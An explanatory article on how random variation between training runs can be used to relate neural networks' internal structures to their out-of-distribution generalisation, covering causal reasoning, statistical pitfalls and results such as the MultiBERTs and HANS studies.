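# Using random variation between training runs to link the internal structure of neural networks to how they generalise

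## What differs when the same network is trained twice

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training searches for weights that make the function do some task well. Training the same network twice on the same data rarely produces the same weights. The two models usually score about the same on a standard test, but they disagree on particular inputs, and they can disagree much more on inputs unlike the training data. Most engineers consider this variation a nuisance because it makes small improvements hard to tell from luck. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, make use of it. They train many copies of a network, measure something inside each one, and check whether the measurement correlates with how each copy handles unfamiliar inputs.

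### How training works, and where chance comes in

The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent. The weights start at random values. The training program takes a small batch of examples, runs the network on them, and computes the loss, a number for how wrong the outputs are. Calculus then gives the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and the program moves all the weights a short step the opposite way:

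$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes all the weights after $t$ steps, $\nabla \ell$ the gradient on the current batch, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the step size. The program repeats this update for each batch, tens of thousands of times for a small image classifier and far more for a language model.

A training run is one complete training of a network. Its configuration is everything the researcher sets, such as the architecture, the data, the learning rate and the weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights a little at each step). *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) likewise counts everything a run needs except the random seed as configuration. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, and it fixes the run's random choices. The main ones are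 the initialisation, meaning the weights before training begins, and the data order, meaning how the program groups the examples into batches and the sequence in which it presents them. Many runs also alter the training examples at random (flipping an image left to right, say) or switch off random parts of the network at each step.

Even with a fixed seed, two runs can differ because of rounding in the arithmetic. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision: adding $10^{-6}$ to $10^8$ and then subtracting $10^8$ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, $10^{-6}$. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most networks train, split long sums among many units. In fast modes, those units add in their partial results in whatever order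 they finish, which can change between two runs of the same program on the same machine. The effect on any single operation is tiny. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) measured a difference of 0.003% in one test, and pointed out that this kind of noise cannot be seeded. Researchers can only switch it off, which makes training slower.

Qiang and colleagues describe fully repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry, even though the repeatable mode of one widely used attention routine can lower its throughput by up to 37.9% in the gradient computation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes software that makes training repeatable to the last bit with little loss of speed. But two laboratories that report the same seed may well have trained different models, because the guarantee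 of repeatability is narrow. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the guarantee in PyTorch, a standard software library for training, covers only one release on one platform. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that the settings that force repeatability on one type of GPU do not remove differences between types.

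### Why a tiny difference is enough

GPU rounding errors can cause large differences in test accuracy between runs, though one might expect them to matter little next to the initialisation. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) trained an image classifier 50 times with one seed and 50 times with different seeds. With the seed fixed, only GPU arithmetic varied, yet the standard deviation of test accuracy was 74% of its value with different seeds. They concluded that GPU noise outweighs the other sources of chance. This conclusion assumes that the sources make separate contributions that add up to the total variation, but later work showed that they do not.

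Summers and Dinneen varied one source of randomness at a time, holding the rest constant, and trained 100 networks for each. The network was a small image classifier that reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Whichever source they varied, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.22 and 0.25 percentage points, and pairs of models disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test pictures. Varying every source at once gave 0.26 points and 10.7%. To find the smallest change that would produce the same spread, they then altered a single weight by the least amount that the computer's number format allows. After three passes through the data, the altered network had 41.27% accuracy and the unaltered one 30.85%. By the end of training they were still different models, but their accuracies were almost equal, at 90.12% and 90.0%.

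Jordan repeated the experiment with thousands of runs and found that differences between runs take time to grow. After one pass through the data, varying a single source of randomness gave 25% to 40% less spread in accuracy than varying them all. After 64 passes, varying only the initialisation gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 for varying everything. Two networks that differed at the start only in one weight, multiplied by 1.001, disagreed on 5.14% of test pictures after 128 passes, while networks trained with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%.

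The most detailed study of this sensitivity is *The Butterfly Effect*, by Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025). They removed all noise from training and confirmed that two untouched copies of a run ended up identical. Then they trained a network to some step $t$, copied it, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies to the end on the same batches in the same order. Any difference at the end had to come from that change.

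To tell whether the difference was substantial they used the loss barrier. One blends the two final sets of weights, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, in varying proportions and asks how much worse the worst blend performs than the two endpoints would lead one to expect:

$$\sup_{\alpha \in (0,1)} \; \ell(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')$$

A barrier near zero means that the two models lie in the same valley of the loss landscape, and a high one means that a ridge separates them. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at initialisation by much less than ordinary hardware noise was enough to produce a ridge. The same change had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training, or about 125 steps into a run of 25,000.

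The barriers between the two copies do not seem to be an artefact of how their neurons are arranged. Neurons within a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, so two models might look far apart but compute the same function. Kwok and colleagues searched for a rearrangement that would bring the two copies together, but the barriers did not shrink. They allow that a better search might find one, but the copies also differed in their internal responses to the same pictures, in a comparison that ignores how the neurons are arranged. A wider and shallower network with a gentler start to training was more stable, though still not stable at initialisation.

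A finding by Summers and Dinneen seems to conflict with this. They removed randomness from the first 50 of 500 training passes, and the final models still varied almost as much, which does not suggest a short sensitive period. But they allowed randomness in the remaining passes and measured accuracy, whereas Kwok and colleagues perturbed training once and measured barriers. Two models in the same valley can still disagree on individual examples. Probably both results hold, with the first moments of training largely determining which valley a run ends in and later noise still changing individual answers within it.

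How much the random seed matters depends on the task and the network's configuration. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked 40 training runs on each of several tasks and sorted the stages of training into a small number of states. On a toy arithmetic task, the runs took different routes through these states, and some learned the general rule thousands of passes before others. On an image task, all 40 runs followed the same route, but the routes differed when the researchers removed two components that normally stabilise such networks. Where runs barely vary, researchers have few differences to link to generalisation.

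These results make it easier to create a population of models, meaning a set of separately trained networks to analyse together, because it hardly matters which source of randomness one varies, provided training lasts long enough. Coakley and Gundersen (2026) relied on this in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, where they ran 186 configurations with 100 seeds each and treated the performance of each configuration as a distribution rather than a single value. However, the seed itself does not explain why one run turned out differently from another.

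### Two rules that fit the same data

A test score normally measures performance on in-distribution (ID) inputs, which resemble the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differ from the training data systematically, such as pencil sketches given to a network trained on photographs. When more than one rule fits the training data, networks with good ID scores can still behave differently on OOD inputs.

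Suppose a network must answer yes or no to strings of opening and closing brackets. It could count the brackets and say yes when there are equally many of each kind, or it could check whether they nest properly, so that every closing bracket pairs with an earlier opening bracket. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the number of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The counting rule requires $o(n) = c(n)$. The nesting rule also requires $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a training set in which every string satisfies both rules or neither.

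| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | yes | yes | training data and ID test |
| `(()))` | no | no | training data and ID test |
| `())(` | yes | no | OOD test only |

ID tests cannot show which rule a network has learned, because both rules get every training string right, but its answer to the third string can. In such a case, the rule that a model applies to OOD inputs is its generalisation rule. Nothing in the data favours nesting, though people who look at the strings tend to think of it, so the rule a network learns depends on the configuration and, in some configurations, on the seed. This makes the bracket task useful for comparing runs. Li and colleagues trained 270 small networks on it, and nearly all had similar ID scores, but their OOD answers differed widely.

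### What researchers look at inside

A structure here means any measurable property of a trained network's internals. Many of the examples come from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, which handle an input as a sequence of positions. Transformers contain attention heads, which assign shares, for each position, to the positions they can draw on. The shares add up to one, and the head passes along a blend of information in those proportions. The grid of shares is called the attention pattern, and researchers can inspect it directly. The bracket networks give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so the shares at that marker show which brackets a head draws on there. If a head gives its largest shares to positions where closing brackets so far outnumber opening ones, it looks like part of a check for correct nesting.

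A component's appearance is weak evidence of what it does, so the usual next step is ablation. The researcher disables the component in the finished model, or flattens it, for instance by making an attention head spread its attention evenly, and runs the model again. If the model's answers change, the component was contributing to them.

Another option is to follow the structure through time using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during or at the end of training. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most interpretability research still treats a trained model as static, although public collections of models with intermediate checkpoints have made training much easier to study. Checkpoints show the order in which things appear within a run. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for a science of AI that studies training, argues for both using checkpoints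 and comparing runs under varied conditions, because an account of the training process applies to every model the process produces rather than to one set of weights.

### Saphra's proposal

Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher then at Harvard and a co-author of the bracket study, explained the reasoning behind such comparisons in a September 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. She said that if a structure and a behaviour correlate across many random initializations, with everything else controlled, "it's likely that they're actually linked". She thinks this supports a much stronger claim about how models work than one model at the end of training can.

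Part of her argument is a criticism of ablation and similar edits. She told Quanta Magazine that shutting off a neuron may ruin a model's French, but perhaps only because that neuron interacts strongly with much of the rest of the network. An explanation of the neuron's function based on this damage could therefore be wrong.

The other part is an analogy with evolution, which Saphra draws in *Interpretability Creationism*. For centuries Europeans saw the bird that raises a cuckoo's chick as a generous host, until an account of how the cuckoo's habits evolved showed that the bird was being tricked. Saphra uses "interpretability creationism" to mean methods that inspect only the final state of a model and ignore how it got there. She thinks such methods make it hard to tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story. She also borrows the idea of vestigial structure from biology. Whales keep the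 remains of hip bones that no longer carry legs, and a network may likewise keep something that formed early in training and no longer matters. Such remnants may even hold the network back, as she thinks neurons specialised for a single class of image do.

She grants, in the version of the essay in The Gradient, that gradient descent is not literally evolution. The likeness is loose, since nothing reproduces or competes within a run. But in both cases, history strongly shapes the outcome. Machine-learning researchers are better placed to study this than biologists, who have only one history of life, because they can repeat training from a new seed as often as their budget allows.

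Her claim is modest as worded, since "linked" could mean several things. The structure might produce the behaviour, it might be a marker that predicts the behaviour without producing it, or both might result from something in the first few hundred steps of the run. "Everything else controlled" is also hard to satisfy once the runs differ in more than their seeds. When a structure and a behaviour go together across many training runs, how strong is that evidence, and what is it evidence of?

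## What an association across training runs can prove

Suppose a researcher trains 50 networks that differ only in their seeds. She checks each trained network for a structure $S$, such as a certain kind of attention head, and measures a behaviour $B$, such as how often the network applies the nesting rule to OOD strings. She finds that the networks with the head apply the rule more often. Before she can conclude that the head causes this difference, she has to show that the association would hold in further runs and rule out other reasons why $S$ and $B$ might vary together. More runs help to rule out chance, but even a very large number would not settle whether the head causes the behaviour.

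### What the seed randomises

One can write a training run as a function $T$ that turns a configuration $c$ and a set of random choices $z$ into final weights $\theta$. Structure and behaviour are then both functions of those weights:

$$\theta = T(c, z), \qquad S = s(\theta), \qquad B = b(\theta)$$

In *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024) similarly treat repeated runs as independent draws from one distribution over weights. The training algorithm and the data determine this distribution, and they test how typical a given model is of it.

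When $c$ is fixed, only $z$ varies. The architecture, data and learning rate are the same in every run, so they cannot explain a correlation between $S$ and $B$. Comparing two published language models does not rule out such explanations. If the model with more syntax-tracking heads is also better at grammar, the reason may be that it is larger or was trained on more text.

But this is not a randomised experiment on $S$. In a randomised drug trial, patients are assigned the drug at random, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else. A seed alters the whole run, so the runs that end up with $S$ also differ from the rest in whatever else the seed changed.

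In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) classify the evidence for interpretability claims using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Associations are on the lowest rung, the effects of interventions are on the next, and counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in one particular case, are at the top. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the rung above. Their example is a chatbot that refuses some requests. If the activity in one layer predicts refusal, that layer might produce the refusal, or an earlier layer might encode something that causes both the activity and the refusal. A correlation across training runs also belongs on the lowest rung, even though each run began with a random draw.

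### Three causal graphs

At least three causal graphs could explain the researcher's correlation. In the table, $E$ is an event early in the run and $M$ is another mechanism in the finished network.

| Account | Graph | Ablate $S$ in the finished model | Keep $S$ from forming in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | $z \to S \to B$ | $B$ changes | $B$ changes |
| Shared origin | $z \to E$, then $E \to S$ and $E \to B$ | $B$ stays | $B$ stays |
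| By-product | $z \to M$, then $M \to S$ and $M \to B$ | $B$ stays | $B$ stays |

Under production, the network's answer on an OOD string depends on the head's output. Under shared origin, something in the first few hundred steps might lead the run to a region where such heads and the nesting rule both tend to develop, although neither depends on the other. Under the by-product account, a different component computes the nesting, and the head attends to misplaced brackets only because that component has already marked them. Li and colleagues suspect something like this of one kind of head in their bracket networks, which they call a possible spandrel, the biologists' term for a side effect of another adaptation.

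The graphs for shared origin and by-product have the same shape, and in both $S$ is a marker. They differ in whether the common cause is still present at the end of training. In the by-product case, $M$ still operates in the finished network, so $S$ will probably keep tracking $B$ for as long as $M$ survives. In the shared-origin case, $E$ is over, so further training could break the association between $S$ and $B$. No graph has an arrow from $B$ to $S$, because the network never sees the OOD inputs in training and its answers to them cannot shape its weights.

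Real experiments are less clear-cut than the predictions in the table. Even under production, $B$ may survive ablation because another component takes over. A structure may also matter only while the network is learning, so that preventing it would have an effect but removing it at the end does not. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) notes that ablating a finished model does not test for this, and that an intervention during training may alter a related factor along with its target. A method that suppresses $S$ but also disturbs $E$ or $M$ will change $B$ under any of the three accounts.

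The order in which $S$ and $B$ appear during training gives a further check. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that if a structure is responsible for a function, one might expect the two to arise together. If the behaviour $B$ is fully in place before the structure $S$ appears, $S$ did not produce it. But if $S$ appears first, all three graphs remain possible, since an early event could easily lead to the structure first and the behaviour later.

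### Why the seed is not an instrument

Economists have a method for getting causal estimates out of messy data when they can find some source of randomness, and a seed looks like an obvious candidate. The method uses an instrumental variable. Suppose a lottery decides which patients get a letter urging them to take a drug. Patients still choose for themselves, so those who take it may be healthier or more careful than those who do not. But if the letter can affect health only by getting people to take the drug, one can compare everyone who got the letter with everyone who did not, and divide the difference in health by the difference in drug-taking. With $Z$ for the instrument, the same calculation for $S$ and $B$ would be

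$$\text{effect of } S \text{ on } B = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z, B)}{\operatorname{Cov}(Z, S)}$$

The instrument must influence $S$ and share no hidden cause with $B$. A seed meets both conditions. The instrument must also affect $B$ only through $S$, which is called the exclusion restriction. *IV-ICL* (2026), a paper on estimating causal effects with neural networks, shows how strict this restriction is. It builds its test data by adding an artificial instrument to data from real randomised trials. The restriction provably holds there because the patients' outcomes existed before the instrument did, and the instrument only helps to generate the artificial treatment. By contrast, a seed comes before everything else in the run and affects $B$ through every weight in the network, of which the weights that make up $S$ may be a tiny part.

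Seed numbers also don't measure a quantity, so using the seed as an instrument means treating each seed as its own category. With one run per seed, these categories predict $S$ perfectly, and the instrumental estimate reduces to the ordinary regression of $B$ on $S$.

A better instrument would be a penalty that discourages $S$ during training, applied in a random half of the runs. It could still violate the exclusion restriction, for the reason Chen and colleagues give, but it acts on far less of the network than a new seed does.

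### When every run has the structure

"It holds across seeds" can mean replication, where $S$ appears in every run or nearly every run, or covariation, where $S$ appears in only some runs and $B$ varies with it. Papers sometimes cite replication to support a causal claim, but it is evidence about a different question.

Previous-token heads in language models are a good example of replication. These heads direct attention from each word, or piece of a word, to the one just before it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for them in Pythia, a public family of language models, using nine seeds at each of four sizes. He averaged the share of attention that each head gave to the preceding position and followed the highest-scoring head in each model through 16 checkpoints. In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention tended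 to appear around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens of text. A single smooth curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores. The heads' locations in the network were much less consistent.

From this one learns that the configuration reliably gives rise to such heads, and that a finding about them in one Pythia model is unlikely to be a fluke of its seed. One does not learn what the heads are for. The correlation coefficient is

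$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(S, B)}{\sigma_S \, \sigma_B}$$

where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_B$ are standard deviations across runs. If all runs have $S$ to the same degree, then $\sigma_S = 0$ and $r$ is zero divided by zero. Every living person has a heart, so no survey of the living could find a correlation between having one and being alive. Evidence on what hearts do has to come from stopping them, and for a structure that every run develops, it has to come from ablation or a training-time intervention.

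The method works only on structures that vary between training runs, and the structures essential to a network are probably among the least likely to vary.

### How many runs

For a structure that does vary, the usual summary is $r$, and Ronald Fisher's transformation gives an approximate 95% interval for it from $n$ runs:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

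Suppose a researcher observes a correlation of $r = 0.5$. With 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.19 to 0.86, so the data are compatible with no relationship and with a very strong one. With 25 runs the interval is 0.13 to 0.75, and with 100 runs it is 0.34 to 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.5 needs at least 16 runs for the interval to exclude zero, and one of 0.3 needs 44. Many studies of language models have fewer runs than that because each run is expensive.

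Fisher's interval assumes that $S$ and $B$ follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. Runs violate this assumption if they fall into separate clusters, with some counting brackets and others following the nesting rule. A safer test is to shuffle the behaviour scores among the runs many times and see how often the shuffled scores give an association at least as strong as the real one. With only a few runs, even a perfect match can be weak evidence. If two of five runs have the head and exactly those two follow the nesting rule, this match would still occur by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two runs from five.

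Studying a rare outcome takes more runs, because a small set may not include it. If a fraction $p$ of runs behave in some way, the chance that $n$ runs include none of them is $(1-p)^n$. An outcome that occurs in 10% of runs is absent from a set of five 59% of the time. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%, and even then the expected number of cases is only about three, which is very few for estimating a correlation.

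### Heads and checkpoints are not runs

A tempting way to get a bigger sample is to count something more plentiful than runs. Ten runs with 20 checkpoints each give 200 pairs of measurements, and for 200 independent pairs the interval around $r = 0.5$ would be a comfortable 0.39 to 0.60. But checkpoints from the same run share a seed and most of a history. Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Survey statisticians have a formula for its cost when one estimates an average from $n$ groups of $m$ measurements:

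$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two measurements from the same group. If it is 0.9, the 200 checkpoints are equivalent to about 11 independent measurements. The arithmetic differs slightly when estimating a correlation, but the reduction in effective sample size is of the same order. Another problem with checkpoints is that nearly everything improves during training, so two quantities that both rise over a run will correlate strongly across its checkpoints even if they are unrelated.

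The same goes for attention heads. The standard small version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 144 heads, so 25 runs contain 3,600 heads but still only 25 draws of the seed. The simplest fix is to reduce each run to one number for $S$ and one for $B$.

Choosing that number is difficult because the third head in layer two of one run has no particular counterpart in another. Trott notes that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary, and lists other ways structures in two models might correspond: their function, when they appear in training, their depth in the network, their connections to other components, and the region of weight space they occupy. Most studies use function, measuring whether a run has at least one head that meets some definition, or how strongly its best head meets it.

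There are many such definitions for any network, and a researcher who tries enough of them will find one that correlates with $B$. If she tests 144 unrelated structures at the usual 5% level and none has any link to $B$, she should still expect about seven to look significant. With 25 runs, $r$ must reach about 0.40 to be significant in a single test. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, raises this threshold to about 0.64. Alternatively, she can search for a promising structure in half of the runs, fix its definition, and test it in the other half. This leaves fewer runs for the test, but she can examine as many structures as she likes in the first half.

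### Noise in the measurements

The researcher never sees the true value of $B$ for a run, only a score on a finite test. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of whether memory helps artificial agents that explore grid maps, separates the sources of error in such scores. Each agent, identified by its training seed, plays on several maps, several times on each. With $n_s$ seeds, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ repeats, and with $V$ for the variance that each source contributes, the variance of the average score on a fixed set of maps is

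$$\frac{1}{n_s}\left(V_{\text{seed}} + \frac{V_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_m} + \frac{V_{\text{noise}}}{n_m n_r}\right)$$

The seed term represents real differences between training runs. The seed-by-map term arises because runs differ in which maps they do relatively well on. The noise term arises because the same weights can perform differently on repeated attempts at the same map. Claims about new maps need a further term outside the brackets, $V_{\text{map}}/n_m$, because some maps are harder for all runs. Only more seeds, not more maps or repeats, can shrink the seed term.

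A correlation across runs depends on the same quantities in another way. What counts is the reliability of each run's score, meaning the share of the variance between scores that reflects real differences between the runs:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{seed}}}{V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}/n_m + V_{\text{noise}}/(n_m n_r)}$$

A longer test does help here. A quick way to estimate reliability is to split the test in two and see whether the runs that do well on one half also do well on the other. Jordan tried this on CIFAR-10 accuracy, with 60,000 networks for each of several lengths of training. Among fully trained networks, the correlation between the halves was almost zero. The seeds that scored higher happened to suit those particular images and were hardly better in general. When runs differ so little in general accuracy, there is almost no variation for a structural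 difference to explain. This is one reason to study OOD behaviour, where runs can differ by far more than measurement error.

Measurements of structure are noisy too. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports on methods that search a model for a circuit, the set of components that carry out some task. The circuits these methods found changed a great deal with the choice of inputs and settings, even within a single model. If a method can find different circuits when applied twice to one network, then finding different circuits in two networks is only weak evidence that the networks differ. The paper recommends repeating the search on resampled inputs and reporting how stable the result is.

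Noise of this kind pulls an observed correlation towards zero. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the correction:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_S \times \text{rel}_B}}$$

If the reliabilities are 0.8 for the structure and 0.9 for the behaviour, correcting for measurement error raises an observed correlation of 0.6 to 0.71. The correction does not make the result more certain, because it widens the confidence interval by the same factor. With 25 runs, the interval goes from 0.27–0.80 to 0.32–0.95, even if the reliabilities are known exactly. The formula also assumes that the errors in $S$ and $B$ are unrelated. If the researcher measures both on the same inputs, a few unusual inputs could push both scores in the same direction and inflate the correlation.

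### Resampling runs and test examples together

Uncertainty about the runs and uncertainty about the test set thus both belong in the final error bar. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, proposed a procedure for this, the Multi-Bootstrap, to go with the 25 repeated trainings of BERT that they released. An ordinary bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data at hand. The Multi-Bootstrap does this for runs and test examples at once:

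1. Draw $n_s$ runs with replacement from the $n_s$ available, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw $n_x$ test examples in the same way, and use this one set for all the runs drawn.
3. Compute the average score over the drawn runs and examples.
4. Repeat, typically 1,000 times, and take the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

To compare two training methods, one computes the difference between them at each repetition. If both versions of a model come from the same pretraining run, the design is paired, and drawing a seed selects both versions. If the two sets of runs have nothing in common, one draws seeds separately for each set. When a pretrained model has several fine-tuned versions (copies trained further on a specific task), Sellam and colleagues first average over those versions so as not to count them as separate runs.

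Sellam and colleagues' worked example concerns gender bias. They measured how closely a model's tendency to link occupations with male or female pronouns follows US employment statistics, over 60 occupations. One remedy was to train the finished models a little longer on text with the pronouns swapped at random, and another was to train new models on such text from the start. The bias measure averaged 0.256 for the extra training and 0.192 for training from the start. The difference looked convincing when they resampled only the seeds ($p = 0.005$). Resampling only the occupations gave $p = 0.053$, and resampling both gave $p = 0.132$, which is weak evidence that training from the start works better. A study with 25 runs can therefore still be overconfident if it ignores the uncertainty that comes from testing only 60 occupations.

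No exact bootstrap exists for crossed data like these, in which every run is tested on every example. According to *Bootstrapping Data Arrays of Arbitrary Order* (2012), resampling each factor independently tends to overstate the variance slightly. The proof by Sellam and colleagues covers average scores. One can apply the same resampling to a correlation between $S$ and $B$, but each new draw of test examples adds noise to the behaviour scores, so the resampled correlations will tend to be somewhat low.

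### Which runs go into the comparison

A correlation also depends on which runs the researcher includes. If they span only a narrow range of $S$, a strong relationship can look weak. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 across a varied population of runs, but one configuration produces only half that population's spread in $S$. If the relationship is linear and otherwise unchanged, the correlation among that configuration's runs is 0.44. The slope, which is the change in $B$ per unit of $S$, stays the same, so it is worth reporting alongside the correlation.

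Chen and colleagues found no correlation across the 25 MultiBERTs between attention to grammatically related words and grammatical ability, even though suppressing that attention during training kept the ability from emerging. Restricted range is a plausible explanation. If every run has enough of a structure, having more may make no difference. The lack of a correlation across seeds is therefore poor evidence that a structure has no effect.

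Discarding failed runs can create a correlation between unrelated properties. Researchers often keep only networks with high ID accuracy, because a network that never learned the task has no generalisation rule to study. Suppose $S$ and $B$ are unrelated across 100 runs, with 25 runs having both, 25 only $S$, 25 only $B$ and 25 neither. Suppose too that either one is enough for high ID accuracy, and that runs with neither fall short. The filter then removes the 25 runs with neither. Half of the 50 remaining runs with $S$ show $B$, while all 25 runs without $S$ show it, so the structure appears to suppress the behaviour. The filter is harmless if every run passes, as in the bracket study, where every network reached 99%. Otherwise, researchers should report how many runs they dropped and check whether the result holds when those runs are included.

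Pooling runs from several configurations can do even more damage, because it brings back the confounding that a fixed configuration removes. Suppose that 90% of the runs in design X carry a certain head and 90% generalise well, while in design Y both figures are 10%. Within each design, the head and good generalisation are independent. With 100 runs of each:

| Runs | Carriers that generalise | Non-carriers that generalise |
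|---|---|---|
| Design X | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Design Y | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Pooled | 82 of 100 (82%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The head makes no difference in either design, yet in the pooled data runs with the head are more than four times as likely to generalise. The pooled correlation is 0.64, with a nominal 95% interval of 0.55 to 0.72. Adding runs would narrow the interval further and make the wrong conclusion, that the head affects generalisation, look better supported.

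*Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) analysed networks from a competition to predict generalisation from measurements of trained models. The networks differed in depth and in regularisation, the settings that restrain the weights during training. Metrics based on the scale of the weights did well over the whole collection but could do poorly among networks of the same depth. Metrics based on the shape of the weights' statistical distribution did well within each depth but could fail when depths were mixed. Anyone who judged the metrics only on the whole collection would have picked one that was worse at comparing networks of the same depth.

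The remedy is to compute the association within each configuration and then combine the results, or to shuffle scores only among runs of the same configuration when testing whether the association could be due to chance. In the bracket study, Li and colleagues pooled 18 configurations of 15 runs each, but also compared networks within configurations for this reason. Studying a single configuration would avoid the problem too, but the result would be evidence about that configuration only. Trott observes that the field has no clear principles for what makes a sample of language models representative. Until it does, an association that recurs within many different configurations is better evidence of a general link than one found in a single configuration with the same total number of runs.

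## How far identically trained models differ in behaviour

Before searching for an internal structure that varies with some behaviour, a researcher needs to know that the behaviour differs between runs. Runs of a single configuration often barely differ on ordinary in-distribution (ID) tests, but on some out-of-distribution (OOD) tests they range from complete failure to moderate success.

### One hundred copies of BERT

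In the best-known demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on natural language inference. The task is to determine whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in data order and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top.

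The training examples, a collection called MNLI, leave room for shortcuts. A hypothesis that reuses the premise's words tends to follow from it, so a model can do well without working out who did what to whom. The OOD test set, HANS, contains sentence pairs for three such shortcuts. In half of its 30 subcategories the shortcut gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one, as in these examples:

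| Shortcut: accept the hypothesis if it is | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

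On in-distribution examples, the 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. On sentence pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "the doctor" and "the lawyer", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, while guessing would give 50%. Researchers later looked for the source of these differences in the loss surface.

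Every copy did badly on the HANS cases where the premise was a passive sentence and the hypothesis reversed the roles, with none getting more than 4% right. A researcher could look for structures that separate good from bad runs on the swaps, but not on these passive cases, because no run did well on them.

McCoy and colleagues changed the initialisation and the data order together. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They fine-tuned a larger version of BERT with every combination of 25 initialisations and 25 data orders on each of three small datasets, and used a 15-by-15 grid on a larger dataset, for 2,100 runs in total. Only the final layer, 0.0006% of the weights, started at random. On one task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same, the standard deviation of the score was 6.1 points overall, 5.8 among runs that shared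 an initialisation and 5.9 among runs that shared a data order. Fixing either source therefore removed almost none of the variation, as in the experiments on image classifiers.

Dodge and colleagues also argue that some seeds are better than others. Their significance tests compare the best and worst seeds, and picking the extremes before testing exaggerates the difference. Their more convincing evidence is that one initialisation ranked in the top three on all four datasets, which would rarely happen by chance.

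### Underspecification

The usual name for this situation, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out ID data, as happens in the bracket task.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish OOD failures caused by underspecification from those that the data make unavoidable. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a network trained on such photographs can improve its ID score by using the ink. Every well-trained network should then have the same defect when the ink is missing. Comparing seeds is useful for studying underspecification, but not for failures like this one, because all the runs share them.

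D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varying only the seed. Mean accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points on brightened images and 0.2 on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. An OOD test can therefore be much harder than the ID test without separating the runs well.

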